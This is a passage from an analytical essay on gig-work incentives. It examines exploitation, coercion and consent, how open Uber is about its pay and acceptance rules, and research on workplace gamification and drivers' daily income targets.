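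His account is weakest on how much a company may keep. He writes that platforms exploit people if they could provide the same benefits on better terms and "simply refuse". Almost any profitable employer could pay slightly more, so this needs some standard of a fair share, and philosophers disagree about what it should be. The most practical proposal he mentions is Alan Wertheimer's, which compares the price with what a hypothetical fair market would produce. Suppose two delivery companies compete for couriers in a town and both offer €60 for a quest. One company leaves, and the other reduces its bonus to €35. Demand and the work have not changed, but couriers accept because they have no other company to work for. That would be good evidence that the company was taking advantage of them, even if it announced the new bonus honestly and well in advance.

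### Agreement backed by insecurity

Burawoy used the term "hegemonic despotism" for consent that depends on the fear of losing one's job. Purcell and Brook (2022), in *At Least I'm My Own Boss!*, think his version explains too little about platforms because it reduces consent to fear, whereas many drivers say they like the work. They ask how people come to choose and value such insecure work. Part of their answer is that governments and companies have taught people to think of themselves as small businesses, responsible for their own success. Welfare systems also threaten people who refuse work with poverty. A driver therefore comes to the app needing money and believing that not having a boss is freedom.

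The article relies on other researchers' fieldwork. Drivers in one North American study blamed low income on their own failure to seize opportunities. In Brazil, drivers valued managing themselves. Purcell and Brook connect this with the drivers' earlier experience of inflexible, badly paid jobs under a manager who was physically present. The comparison with ordinary jobs helps explain why drivers can sincerely praise the app, and they may be right that it is better than what they had.

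Purcell and Brook say that enjoying the work doesn't reduce the exploitation in it, even for part-time drivers who spend the extra money on things they care about. One study they discuss describes drivers who came to see cycling to work as a lost chance to earn a fare. That is a little sad, but it is not obvious that anyone has wronged these drivers. Nothing a contented driver says could count against the theory, because it already explains why she is content. The theory is more useful as a warning that attitudes formed under insecurity are poor evidence of fairness than as proof that the bargain is unfair.

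A worker can also feel both fear and gratitude towards the same manager. The sociologist Alex Wood studied supermarket workers who received extra hours as favours, which he calls "schedule gifts". A cashier whose contract guarantees too few hours to live on may be genuinely thankful for a Saturday shift. But her manager can give the next one to a colleague, so she has a reason to keep him happy even if he never threatens her. Her gratitude also depends on the company having guaranteed her so few hours. On the fair-offer view, the Saturday shift is an extra option, while Wood's research draws attention to who controls the hours she will need next month.

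An app can hand out work in much the same way. Kambria Dumesnil (2026), in *The Case for Regulating App-Based Work*, recalls accepting deliveries that barely covered her petrol "in hopes of staying in the good graces of a machine". She was arguing for regulation, and her experience alone doesn't show how common this is. But Uber's status levels for Californian couriers explicitly tie their choice of hours to their acceptance rate.

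### When a bad alternative makes an offer coercive

Susser mentions the philosopher Chris Meyers's reply to the view that circumstances coerce a worker who has to accept an offer. Meyers argues that a sweatshop owner did not create the workers' desperate conditions and has only added to their options, so if he wrongs them, it isn't by forcing them to act against their will.

This seems right, and it avoids a problem with the view that an incentive is coercive whenever no rational person could be expected to resist it. That view would count a very generous job offer to a starving man as coercion. A better test is whether the company threatens the worker or controls the alternative she fears. If the company merely finds her in a bad position, it is at worst guilty of exploitation.

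Car debt is a good test of whether accepting an incentive makes it fair, because a driver may owe money on the thing she needs for the job. Say her car costs her $150 a week, and she clears $15 an hour after petrol. She has to drive ten hours before she earns anything for herself. On Thursday she is still short of the $150, and the app offers her a $150 quest, a bonus for completing a set number of trips.

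If the driver got her car loan from her own bank before she thought of driving for work, and the company doesn't know about it, the quest is an ordinary offer and may be a welcome one. But if the company recruited her with talk of high earnings, arranged the loan and takes the payments out of her fares, it has helped to create the need that makes the quest hard to refuse. It is then more to blame if the quest pays poorly. If the company will close her account unless she completes the quest, that is a threat. She probably has no acceptable alternative while she still owes money on the car, so this is coercion.

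A defender of fair offers could say that she chose to buy the car, and that she can drive it for a competitor. Both points reduce the company's responsibility, though the second helps her only if a competitor pays better. The first depends on how well she understood the commitment. In *How Do Workers Think About The Costs and Benefits of Freelance Work?*, Freeland, Garin and Koustas (2026) found that the taxes and expenses of freelance work are not prominent in workers' minds, including those who have been self-employed. The couriers in Fisher's survey were especially likely to say that drawbacks such as vehicle running costs were worse than they had expected. A driver may learn the full cost of the car only after she owes too much on it to stop driving.

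### Side earners and people who live on the app

The two sides often have different workers in mind. A teacher who delivers food two evenings a month can easily ignore a bad quest. The freedom to choose hours is worth less to someone whose whole income comes through the app, because she has to work when there are orders. *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists weak demand and intense competition among the reasons workers can't use the flexibility platforms advertise, and notes that precarious freelancers stay available around the clock.

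Side earners are probably the majority, at least in food delivery. Fisher found that the vast majority of motorcycle couriers worked less than 60 hours a month. So Susser's claim that the typical gig worker depends on the income looks doubtful for that market, though someone who works few hours can still badly need the money. Full-time riders also do a disproportionate share of the work. If four couriers ride 40 hours a month each and one rides 160, the part-timers are 80% of the workforce but do only half the riding.

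A benefit for drivers who work long hours can hurt those who work part-time. Fisher modelled a Californian scheme that pays drivers towards health insurance once they have worked enough hours. If workers bore some of the cost through lower hourly pay, part-timers would lose money and get no insurance. Fisher found that workers as a whole would be worse off if they bore even 40% of the cost this way. Estimates for compulsory employer health insurance in general put the workers' share at about twice that.

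That is a good reason to design such rules carefully, but adding up gains and losses does not determine what is fair. A society might reasonably accept that a million side earners lose a little so that a smaller number of full-time couriers can see a doctor. Fisher's result also depends on how much of the cost the companies pass on.

Workers do not always want what companies or their critics assume. The Social Market Foundation's *Rides and responsibilities* (2021) reported that Deliveroo riders favoured self-employment by a wide margin and were as happy as other workers. Deliveroo helped to make the report possible, but the finding is believable given how much other couriers value flexibility. In Malaysia, however, *Flexibility and Social Protection in the Gig Economy* (2026) found that many digital freelancers preferred fixed schedules when researchers asked them to choose between jobs.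 Freelancers were also willing to pay more for retirement savings when they had greater freedom over when and where they worked. They did not see freedom and protection as a trade-off, as companies and some of their critics tend to, though the experiment doesn't show whether a platform could afford to provide both.

Theorists who consider a job exploitative need not want to ban it. Susser notes that if a badly paid job is someone's best option, removing it may leave her poorer. He follows Allen Wood in distinguishing rules that restrain the stronger party, such as labour standards, from measures that give the weaker party more to fall back on, such as a basic income. A guaranteed income would let a courier refuse a poor quest without anyone having to define a good one, but it would cost far more than a rule about bonuses.

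### Bargaining over the rules

Another proposal is that workers' consent becomes legitimate if they can bargain collectively over the rules they work under. A driver on her own can't really negotiate, since the app only lets her accept or decline a trip at the stated fare. If she refuses a quest, she loses the bonus and the company hardly notices. If 300 couriers refuse together on a rainy Friday, customers don't get their dinners, and the company loses money and has a reason to improve its terms. Each worker also loses less by refusing with others than by refusing alone.

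The machine operators in Burawoy's factory played their game under a collective agreement, which gave them far more protection than a courier whose targets may change next week has. But the union would not take up complaints that the contract did not cover, so an operator's ability to object depended on what earlier negotiators had included.

An agreement for couriers would need to cover some matters that a factory contract could leave out. It could set a minimum base rate, so the company cannot fund a bonus by cutting ordinary pay. It could also require notice before targets change and guarantee that turning down a quest does not affect who gets the next order. These terms are more important than the size of any one bonus because they determine what a courier keeps when she declines an incentive.

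Bargaining may not be enough. Workers have to be able to hold out, and a courier with no savings would find it hard to refuse a bonus. Archibald expected that Foodpanda could end a boycott in Budapest by announcing one. The law may also hinder bargaining. Susser quotes Dubal's observation that Amazon's app-based delivery drivers in the United States lack the protected right to organise because the company does not treat them as employees. Riders who want to remain self-employed may distrust a union that seems likely to bargain that status away.

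Majorities can neglect minorities as well. Suppose full-time couriers run the union and accept a lower base rate in return for a large bonus at fifty deliveries a week. Most part-timers can never reach fifty, so they are worse off even though their representatives agreed to the deal. The vote shows that a majority could accept the terms, but it does not amount to valid consent from everyone who works under them. An outvoted courier still needs to be able to turn down the scheme without losing her livelihood.

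### Whether a worker can afford to refuse

Much of this dispute is about what happens to a worker who refuses an incentive. Proponents of the fair-offer view assume that she is no worse off than before, and critics describe people for whom that isn't true. A sensible criterion is therefore whether a worker who refuses can still pay for necessities, from her base pay or another source, and keep her access to later work. Losing the bonus itself doesn't count as being worse off, because otherwise no bonus could meet the criterion.

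The teacher who works two evenings a month can afford to refuse almost anything the app offers, but the Go-Jek drivers could not afford to ignore the daily bonus. Even within one app, a worker can be able to refuse one incentive but not another. A courier, for example, might be able to pass up a weekend quest but not to decline many ordinary orders, if declining them would mean losing the right to choose her hours.

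*Freedom under algorithms* (2025) argues that a choice is free only if the person making it can reasonably foresee its consequences. The article gives the example of someone who orders the healthiest dish on the menu and keeps getting something unrelated to her order. A driver who doesn't know whether declining a trip will affect her next offer is in a somewhat similar position, and she may accept a poor trip just to be safe. The article does not specify how much foresight is enough, and even a human manager's reactions are hard to predict.

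An incentive can be fair even if the worker is too poor to refuse it. A restaurant that offers a penniless cook a permanent job at twice the usual wage has done nothing wrong. But he would have accepted half as much, so his acceptance is weak evidence that the wage is fair. To judge that, we have to look at the wage, the hours and what other restaurants pay. When a worker understood the terms and could easily have refused, her agreement is much better evidence, and an outsider who still calls the bargain unfair owes her an explanation.

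Whether a worker could afford to refuse an incentive is a separate question from whether the company manipulated her into accepting it. Imagine a retired engineer who drives because he enjoys meeting people and could stop tomorrow. The app tells him he has a 90% chance of finishing a quest when its own forecast is 40%, so he stays out until midnight. The company manipulated him, even though he could afford to refuse. An honest forecast would have sent him home. The courier who saw the true forecast and stayed out to pay her rent has the opposite problem. She was not misled, but she lacked the base pay or savings to act on what she knew.

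## Whether workers can see the rules and the pay

The retired engineer would have gone home if the app had shown him its true forecast. His case suggests that an incentive is persuasion when its terms are open and manipulation when it depends on something the company hides. Uber is a good test of this rule because it once hid a great deal from its drivers and has since revealed some of it.

### Accepting trips blind

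Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, studied what Uber drivers could see in 2014 and 2015. They collected about 1,350 items, mainly from five online forums, and interviewed seven drivers. They warn that drivers who post on forums may have stronger opinions or more problems than other drivers, but the app features these posters describe could affect anyone who used the app.

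An Uber driver had about 15 seconds to accept a request, without seeing the destination or the fare. Jason, a driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, said he might drive 15 minutes to pick up somebody who was going half a mile. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the remaining $4, which left the driver no more than $3.20 before paying for petrol. Drivers had to accept most requests, typically 80% or 90%, and could lose their accounts for cancelling unprofitable trips. Hiding the destination also had a good purpose, since it could stop drivers from refusing to go to certain neighbourhoods.

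The surge-price map gave drivers some information, but they could not rely on it. The price depended on the passenger's location, so a driver who had entered a zone showing 3.5 times the normal fare might get a request at 1.5 times. When many drivers headed for the same zone, the surge could disappear. Forum members advised newcomers not to chase surges.

Uber also described predicted demand in much the same words as measured demand. One driver asked why the company had announced the biggest night of the year when there was hardly any business. Support replied that the predictions were based on previous years' data and could never be completely accurate.

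A driver who accepted a trip blind knew what information Uber was withholding and could allow for it by assuming an average trip. If she mistook a forecast for a measurement, she did not know there was anything to allow for. The forecast was therefore closer to manipulation, even if blind acceptance cost her more money.

### Trip details as a reward

In 2019 Uber began to give some of the missing information to drivers who qualified for it. Uber (2019) told drivers in New Zealand that those with Gold status or above could see a trip's duration and direction before accepting it if they kept an acceptance rate of at least 85%. It added that drivers did not have to use the feature.

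Such information is mainly useful for declining bad trips, and the 85% rule limited how many a driver could decline. Suppose 30 of every 100 requests are not worth taking. A driver who sees the details can identify all 30, but if she declines more than 15, she loses access to the details. She does better than a driver who declines 15 at random, but she still makes 15 trips she would rather refuse.

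Vasudevan and Chan found drivers on the forum planning around this limit. One accepted almost all non-airport rides so that he could decline short trips from the airport and stay within the limit. Another valued the programme because he could now tell when a distant pickup would pay. Vasudevan and Chan object that it taught drivers to treat the information they needed for a rational decision as something to earn. The objection is fair, but it has little to do with hidden rules, because Uber had published the 85% threshold.

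Uber has since dropped this arrangement in much of the United States. Axios' *Uber expands trip transparency for drivers* (2022) reported that more drivers would see fares and routes before accepting. The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Upfront Pricing Makes a Move Into New Markets*, a post on a blog for drivers, noted that drivers in the new markets would not need any particular acceptance rate. Acceptance rates still matter in other ways. Under Uber's terms (2026), drivers in higher tiers get more requests that nobody else can take, and qualifying for a tier may depend on the acceptance rate. An older version of the programme, which covers New York City, Colorado, Washington and Oregon, still shows trip direction and time in some places to drivers who accept at least 75% of requests, or 60% in Denver. On another page about the programme, Uber warns that drivers may lose these details if their acceptance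 rate falls below 85%, and says that availability varies by location.

Uber announced in *More choice on trip requests* that it would no longer post its rates per mile and per minute for American drivers, because they see the fare on every request. Fares now also reflect factors such as demand at the destination. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch complained in The Markup's *Secretive algorithm will now determine Uber driver pay in many cities* (2022) that the secrecy of the fare formula made fares impossible to verify. The fare is clearly more useful than the rates for deciding whether to take a trip, but a driver who suspects that her pay has gone down can no longer check it against a published rate.

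### What drivers' records showed

Finding out how pay has changed takes many drivers' records. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) pooled the records of 258 Uber drivers in the UK. Data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, requested this data on behalf of drivers who volunteered. The files covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The trips were not numbered, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by their times.

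The study compares the periods before and after dynamic pricing, which Uber announced in London in February 2023 and extended across the UK by that summer. Before the change, the fare depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed share, 20% at first and later 25%. Uber now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The app does not show drivers what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

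| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare (mean) | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare (median) | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour, excluding waiting | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

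Most of the fall in pay came from waiting. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-on time carrying passengers or driving to collect them before the change, and about 53% after it. If the share had stayed at 60%, they would have earned

35.91 × 0.60 = £21.55 an hour

Extra waiting therefore accounts for roughly £2.50 of the £3.14 drop. A driver can't see this loss in the fare for a trip, however clearly the app displays that fare.

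Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Their average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than in the whole sample, but by their figures it is smaller. The discrepancy may be because they adjusted only one set of figures for inflation.

Uber's average share of fares can stay the same even when its share varies widely between trips. If Uber keeps 11% of one fare, 29% of another and 35% of a third, its mean share is 25%. Uber has said that its share remained stable for years, and the unchanged mean supports this. In the drivers' records, though, Uber sometimes kept more than half the fare and sometimes lost money. It tended to keep a larger share of expensive fares, on which drivers earned less per minute. Uber now shows drivers its average share for the week, but they could not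 see this pattern from that figure.

The 38% rise in what Uber kept per hour is less striking than it looks because the earlier period, from January 2020 to February 2022, includes the worst of the pandemic and a year in which the commission was still 20%. The records have no usable figures on Uber's share for the year just before dynamic pricing.

The researchers also tested whether drivers could still predict their pay from experience. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each, and scored its predictions for the next year. A perfect score is 1, and a model that does worse than always guessing the average scores below 0. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. Pay was still following patterns, since a model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, and one trained on trips from as far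 back as 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023. The −54 may partly reflect a weakness in the model, but some of what drivers had learned does seem to have stopped working for a while.

Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused all these changes. Drivers told them that Uber had recruited many new drivers, which would also make each driver wait longer for a trip. The volunteers may have had more trouble with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 UK drivers, but the company's own records are far better evidence about pay than forum posts.

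One driver challenged Uber about its cut, wanting to know how it had divided the passenger's money. The driver recalled the reply as "you saw the upfront price, you took it, that means you accept it". This reply reflects the fair-offer view and would be a reasonable answer to someone who regretted taking a trip, but it did not explain the split.

### Pay that varies from driver to driver

Veena Dubal objects to more than secrecy. She uses "algorithmic wage discrimination" to mean paying workers different hourly rates for broadly similar work, using formulas that keep changing and that draw on data about each worker's behaviour. A company that knew which drivers accepted low offers could then offer them less. In a passage that Binns and colleagues quote, she argues that such systems undermine economic stability by "transforming the basic terms of how workers are paid". A driver who understood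 the formula might still not know whether she would earn enough to pay the rent. Publishing a formula would not make it fair, either. *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* notes that African-American workers receive lower customer ratings, which feed into the algorithms that determine their work and pay.

Uber told The Markup that its upfront fares take account of base fares, expected trip length, demand at the destination and surge pricing, none of which is specific to the driver. But in February 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. This could mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them, which would suit everybody, or paying less to drivers who rarely decline trips. To tell the difference, a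 researcher would need to compare what Uber offered two drivers for the same trip at the same time.

The evidence from 2026 does not include such a comparison. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School, who analysed 50,000 trips by three long-serving drivers in Florida and Texas. In Uber's early years, the drivers kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar passengers paid. By 2026, Uber's average share had passed 50% in many American cities, although Uber calculates its share after deducting insurance and other costs.

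Sherman also compared 100 nearly identical trips by one driver on the same 60-mile road. Uber reported insurance and operating costs of $13.75 to $50 per trip. The day, time and type of service did not explain the variation, but reported costs were higher when the passenger paid more and when the driver earned less. Sellers concludes that the algorithm "is pricing workers", but one driver's trips can't show that Uber pays different drivers differently. They do raise doubts about Uber's disclosures, because a driver can't use the reported cost to work out what Uber actually keeps if that cost rises whenever more of the fare is left after the driver is paid.

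A court may get to see more. Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that Worker Info Exchange International has sued in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries, claiming that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. Dynamic pricing reached London two years after that date, so the figure presumably covers other changes too. The suit also alleges breaches of privacy law (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*). The Oxford study relied on data from Worker Info Exchange, so the study and the lawsuit are not independent.

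### Would it still work if she knew?

The hidden-influence account of manipulation suggests a more precise rule than "hide nothing". An influence passes this disclosure test if it would still work on a target who knew how it worked. A €60 bonus for six deliveries passes, because a courier who knows that the company offers it to get food delivered still wants the €60. Uber's announcement of the biggest night of the year would probably fail, because fewer drivers would have gone out if Uber had said that it was guessing from last year's figures.

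Blind acceptance is a harder case for the test. Drivers knew that Uber hid destinations and that they would sometimes drive a long way for $3.20, but they accepted the trips because they could lose their accounts if they didn't. Threats pass the test easily, since a threat works only if the target knows about it. At best, then, the test detects trickery, and an influence that passes may still be coercive or exploitative.

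It can also rule out harmless conduct. If a supervisor praises a new clerk partly because praise makes people work harder, the praise may stop working once he explains this to her, but he has hardly wronged her if he meant what he said.

Some workers understand a game and still feel driven by it, like Sarah Mason with her Lyft rating, or the driver in Vasudevan and Chan's study who compared the job to an addiction. A supporter of the test could reply that this is compulsion, which is a different problem from manipulation. That may be the right word, but a company that builds a compulsive game does little for workers by describing it accurately on a help page.

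An influence may also keep working after disclosure because people did not take the disclosure in. Klenk cites research in which telling people that an advertisement was personalised did not significantly alter their decisions. They may not have minded the personalisation, or the label may have meant nothing to them. The test therefore has to be what would happen if the person understood the influence, which is much harder to find out than whether she saw a notice.

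The philosopher Hao Wang thinks that transparency can itself be manipulative. His example is the FICO score, which most American lenders use to judge whether people will repay a loan. FICO publishes the main factors, such as paying bills on time. People then try to score well, and gradually come to see the standards as natural and objective. They stop asking whether the system is fair, and lenders benefit from their good behaviour. Drivers might similarly come to see a published acceptance rate of 85% as what any decent driver does.

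Klenk agrees that transparency can be manipulative, but not for Wang's reason. He points out that following norms is an ordinary human trait and not obviously a weakness. Accurate information about an unfair scoring system does not worsen the position of people already subject to it. Klenk focuses instead on why the company chose to disclose something in one way rather than another, and suggests comparing the method it picked with the others available. Uber could show drivers its share of every fare, but it shows a weekly average instead. If it chose the average because it would keep them quiet, Klenk would call that manipulation, even though the figure is true.

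This is a useful warning about motives, but it doesn't excuse companies' secrecy, because a true figure is more useful to a driver than no figure, even if Uber published it for a bad reason.

### What the courier would have to know

The platform could truthfully tell the courier who is six deliveries short that it displays the number remaining because couriers who see it ride for longer. That would explain how the message works, but she still would not know whether to go home.

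The courier mainly needs to see the platform's hidden forecast that she has a 40% chance of finishing, because staying is worthwhile for her only if her chance is above 50%. The platform should show the forecast next to the number of remaining deliveries, while she can still stop. She also needs to know roughly how reliable the forecast is. If the platform's forecasts are sound, about 40 of every 100 couriers it gave a 40% chance in the past will have finished. If only 25 did, the figure would mislead her even if the company believed it.

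The platform would also have to tell her whether being close to a bonus affects which orders she gets. Domingo suspected it did but couldn't check. She needs to know what she would lose by stopping besides the €60, such as priority for tomorrow's orders. She does not need the source code or the full pay formula, which would probably take her longer to understand than the six deliveries would take.

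A company could object that publishing the forecast would make it wrong, but that is a reason to update the forecast rather than hide it. Suppose the company expects 90 orders over the three hours and has 18 couriers on the road, who each need six orders to earn the bonus. They will average five, so most will miss it. If three see the forecast and go home, the other 15 will average six, and their chances will improve. The company could then update the forecast, just as Uber already updates one of its demand maps for couriers every ten minutes.

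The platform could run the disclosure test as an experiment by showing the forecast to a random half of its couriers. Some who saw a 40% chance would keep riding for the challenge, or because they had nothing better to do that evening, and they would have no complaint about the quest's odds. But if couriers with poor odds went home much more often when they could see the forecast, the company would know that many couriers without it were staying out only because they didn't know their chances. If the company then went back to showing only the number of deliveries left, in order to keep couriers riding, most of the philosophical accounts would call that manipulation.

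## Whether the games serve workers' own goals

A platform that is open about its games could also argue that they help workers do what they already want to do. A driver saving for a deposit may find it hard to go out to work on a wet Tuesday, and a weekly target could help her keep to her plan. On this view, an incentive is legitimate if it leads workers to do what they would endorse on reflection, even if it works partly because they dislike leaving things unfinished.

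Games can plausibly serve volunteers' own goals. In *The Power and Pitfalls of Gamification*, Milkman (2021) describes an experiment with 4,000 new Wikipedia editors, who had already chosen to work on an encyclopedia. The economist Jana Gallus gave symbolic awards to a randomly chosen subset of the deserving editors, and those who received one were 20% more likely to volunteer again the next month. Milkman concludes that gamification works best when it makes people's existing goals more exciting to pursue.

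An employer's goals may differ from its workers'. Kim and Werbach discuss Keas, a game-like wellness programme that helps employees get healthier while cutting their employer's healthcare costs. They would judge it differently if the employer used it to find people at risk of serious illness and fire them. Employees might play just as eagerly in either case, so their eagerness can't show that a game serves their goals.

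### A basketball game for salespeople

Mollick and Rothbard (2013), in *Mandatory Fun*, tested the effects of a game that management imposed on salespeople at a fast-growing technology company. The salespeople persuaded businesses to offer discount coupons online and earned commission on the coupons sold. Rothbard (2012), in a lecture also titled *Mandatory Fun*, described more than 200 salespeople in three groups, one with the game and two without.

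Professional designers gave the game a basketball theme. A sale to a promising lead was a "layup", and a sale that began with a cold call was a "jump shot", which scored more. Large screens showed the leaders. According to strategy+business' *Forced Fun Is No Fun at All*, the contest lasted 18 days and the prize was a bottle of champagne.

The researchers measured consent by asking players whether they had followed the game closely, understood its rules and found it fair. Milkman reports that, on average, the game improved neither sales nor mood. Players who consented felt better about their work but did not sell more. Those who didn't consent felt worse, and their performance fell slightly. "Our goals are not a game," one of them complained. Winning made little difference to what people thought of the game.

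In Knowledge at Wharton's *People love games but does gamification work*, Ethan Mollick suggests that these salespeople may already have been so motivated that a game could not add much. If so, the result may not apply to duller work that pays no commission.

The researchers controlled who got the game but not who consented to it. A worker who liked her manager may have welcomed the game and also enjoyed her month for reasons unrelated to it. Surveys at the start and end of the contest reduce this problem but don't remove it. In a follow-up laboratory experiment, Mollick and Rothbard found that people were more likely to consent when they saw a game as legitimate and felt some control over their part in it.

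Their three questions measure something close to workplace consent. A salesperson could answer yes to all of them and still think she would be better off without the game. Still, the willing players had a more enjoyable few weeks with no measured downside, and most of them would probably endorse that. The game harmed people who did not want to play, and the company gained no measurable sales by including them, so it could have let them sit out. The game designer Sebastian Deterding made a similar point when he told Knowledge at Wharton that people who play for leisure choose a game that suits their mood and switch it off when they have had enough.

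Some workers may not want any game at work. *Are we having fun at work yet*, in strategy+business, describes interviews at two European telemarketing firms that ran sales contests for prizes such as fancy pens. Many employees were annoyed or anxious about having to take part, and some relied on keeping work and play separate.

### Trousers and jackets

Workers can also turn a measurement into a game without being asked. Ranganathan and Benson (2020), in *A Numbers Game*, studied an Indian factory that made men's suits. In late 2012, managers installed scanners on two of its nine trouser lines and one of its three jacket lines. A worker scanned each garment before sewing it, and a small screen showed how many she had done and her efficiency as a percentage of her target.

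The workers earned a fixed daily wage, and supervisors did not use the new data to reward or punish anyone. Workers still began competing with their own past scores. Ranganathan and Benson call this "auto-gamification". One worker said that if she reached 80% today, she would try for 81% tomorrow. Many aimed for 100%, although the factory's engineers expected only 80% and the average was about 60%.

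Efficiency rose by 8.1 percentage points (about 12.5%) on the trouser lines with scanners, relative to the other trouser lines. It fell by 9.4 points on the jacket line with scanners, relative to the other jacket lines. The researchers attribute the difference to how well the count fitted the work. Sewing a straight seam on trousers was monotonous, and more seams meant a better day. Jacket makers saw their work as a craft and cared about wrinkles as well as quantity. One found it hard not to get drawn into the "countdown game" but did not enjoy it.

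Only one jacket line had scanners, so something else about that line could have lowered its output. But a comparison within the trouser lines supports the researchers' explanation. Simple operations gained about five points and the most complex ones lost about four, although the gain fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

Workers on simple tasks got some relief from boredom. One worker had done the same operation for years without much liking it, but she liked the machine. The workers' wages were fixed, so they were not paid for the extra output, and a 12.5% rise in output reduced the wage cost of each piece to about 89% of its previous level (1 / 1.125). In Burawoy's factory, an operator at 140% reduced the wage cost of each piece by about the same proportion, but he took home 24% more than he would have at 100%. A trouser maker could reasonably be glad of the game and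 still think she deserved a share of the gains.

### Daily earnings targets

Drivers may also set goals for themselves, such as earning $200 a day. A strict target of this kind leads a driver to work long hours on bad days and stop early on good ones. Suppose she makes $20 an hour on Monday and $40 an hour on Friday. She reaches $200 after ten hours on Monday and five on Friday, earning $400 for 15 hours' work. If she worked seven and a half hours each day, she would earn

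(7.5 × 20) + (7.5 × 40) = $450

for the same total. Unless the target helps her in some other way, such as getting her out of the house, it costs her $50.

Economists disagree about how common this behaviour is. In *Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers*, Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2026) trace the debate to a 1997 study by Colin Camerer and colleagues, which found strong evidence of the behaviour among New York cab drivers. Later taxi studies have challenged that finding or narrowed the conditions under which it holds.

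Researchers usually calculate hourly pay by dividing a day's earnings by recorded hours. If a driver earns $200 in eight hours but spends two more running errands with the meter off, the records may show ten hours at $20 instead of eight at $25. This error makes the day look longer and worse paid, so drivers can seem to work more when pay is low even if they don't.

Experiments avoid this problem by changing pay at random. Ekman and colleagues tested 109 sellers of a Stockholm street paper, most of them homeless or in insecure housing. The sellers normally earned 40 kronor a copy. A coin flip decided whether they received an extra 10 kronor per electronic sale on the October issue or the November issue. Sellers with the October bonus sold more papers that month. If they had been working toward a fixed income target, they should have sold fewer. When the researchers applied the taxi studies'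 method to the same sellers' earlier records, they got a false result of strong income targeting.

The sellers who had to wait knew their bonus was coming, so they may have saved some effort for November, which would exaggerate the difference. Ekman and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence against targeting rather than as a measure of how strongly people respond to pay. An earlier experiment with Uber drivers also found that they worked more when pay rose. There is also some evidence for targeting. Swiss bicycle messengers worked more when their pay went up but put in less effort per hour, and Kenyan bicycle-taxi drivers seemed to work according to how much cash they needed that day.

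What workers can see while they work may explain part of the disagreement. For *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, Adamo and Cantarella (2026) recruited 1,632 people in Great Britain who do paid online studies to find emojis in grids. The grids grew larger while the pay per grid stayed the same, and participants could skip ahead at any time. They could see the pay throughout, and pay below what they expected affected their effort about twice as much as pay above it. In their ordinary working weeks, the same people did not react more strongly to disappointing pay than to good pay, and many did not notice unexpected changes.

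Finding emojis for a few minutes is very different from driving a night shift, and the experiment did not test messages about targets. But it suggests that an app can make people care about a shortfall by displaying it.

### How a message prolongs a shift

Uber's app had frequently shown such prompts when drivers tried to log off, Noam Scheiber wrote in *How Uber Uses Psychological Tricks to Push Its Drivers' Buttons*, the 2017 New York Times article that reported the Tampa message. Some drivers saw how far they were from earning an arbitrary sum for the day, and others how far they were from matching the previous week's earnings. Uber responded that any driver could stop work by tapping a button.

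A simple calculation shows why a prompt could work. Suppose a driver has made $320, and another trip would take half an hour and pay $10. She values half an hour at home at $14, so she should go home. But if the app has made $330 feel like a target, and she weighs a shortfall twice as heavily as a gain, the $10 feels like $20 and she takes a trip she would not have made for the money alone. Once she reaches $330, the next $10 feels like $10 again and she stops.

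Critics treat platforms' use of income targeting as a well-understood trick. *Beyond Riding* (Hsieh, Regan and colleagues, 2025) cites research that describes platforms as using it to keep drivers "grinding" for long hours. The evidence on targeting is mixed, so critics should be more cautious about how many drivers respond this way. But the mixed evidence doesn't exonerate the platforms, because a driver who normally has no target may still respond to one on her screen.

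A prompt could also help. A driver who always goes home at $200 gives up her best hours at busy times such as New Year's morning. If she tends to regret stopping early, she might welcome a message saying that the next hour should pay twice her usual rate. "You're $10 away from making $330" would be less useful, because the app could show it whether the next hour will pay well or terribly.

The button design seems less important. The Tampa app had already highlighted "Keep driving", but Truth on the Market points out that it listed "Go offline" first and that nobody outside the company knew whether either feature affected drivers. This correction is fair, but it doesn't explain the arbitrary target.

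Scheiber also described an experiment at Lyft in 2013. The company told one group of drivers how much more they could earn by moving from a slow period, such as Tuesday morning, to a busy one, such as Friday night. It told another group that they were losing the same amount by staying with the slow one. Drivers who got the message about losses scheduled more busy hours, but Lyft decided not to use that message.

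Lyft deserves credit for its restraint, but the experiment doesn't show which message led to better decisions. The gain message may have led drivers to underrate a real opportunity, or the loss message may have led them to give up Friday evenings they valued more than the money. Lyft could have learned more by asking drivers, a month after they switched, whether they wanted to keep their Friday shifts.

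### When a score replaces the goal

Asking drivers later is less useful if the game has changed what they want. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls one such change value capture. A person begins with goals that are rich and hard to put into words, then enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and starts basing her decisions on that version instead. For example, someone may buy a step counter to become healthier and end up caring mainly about the steps.

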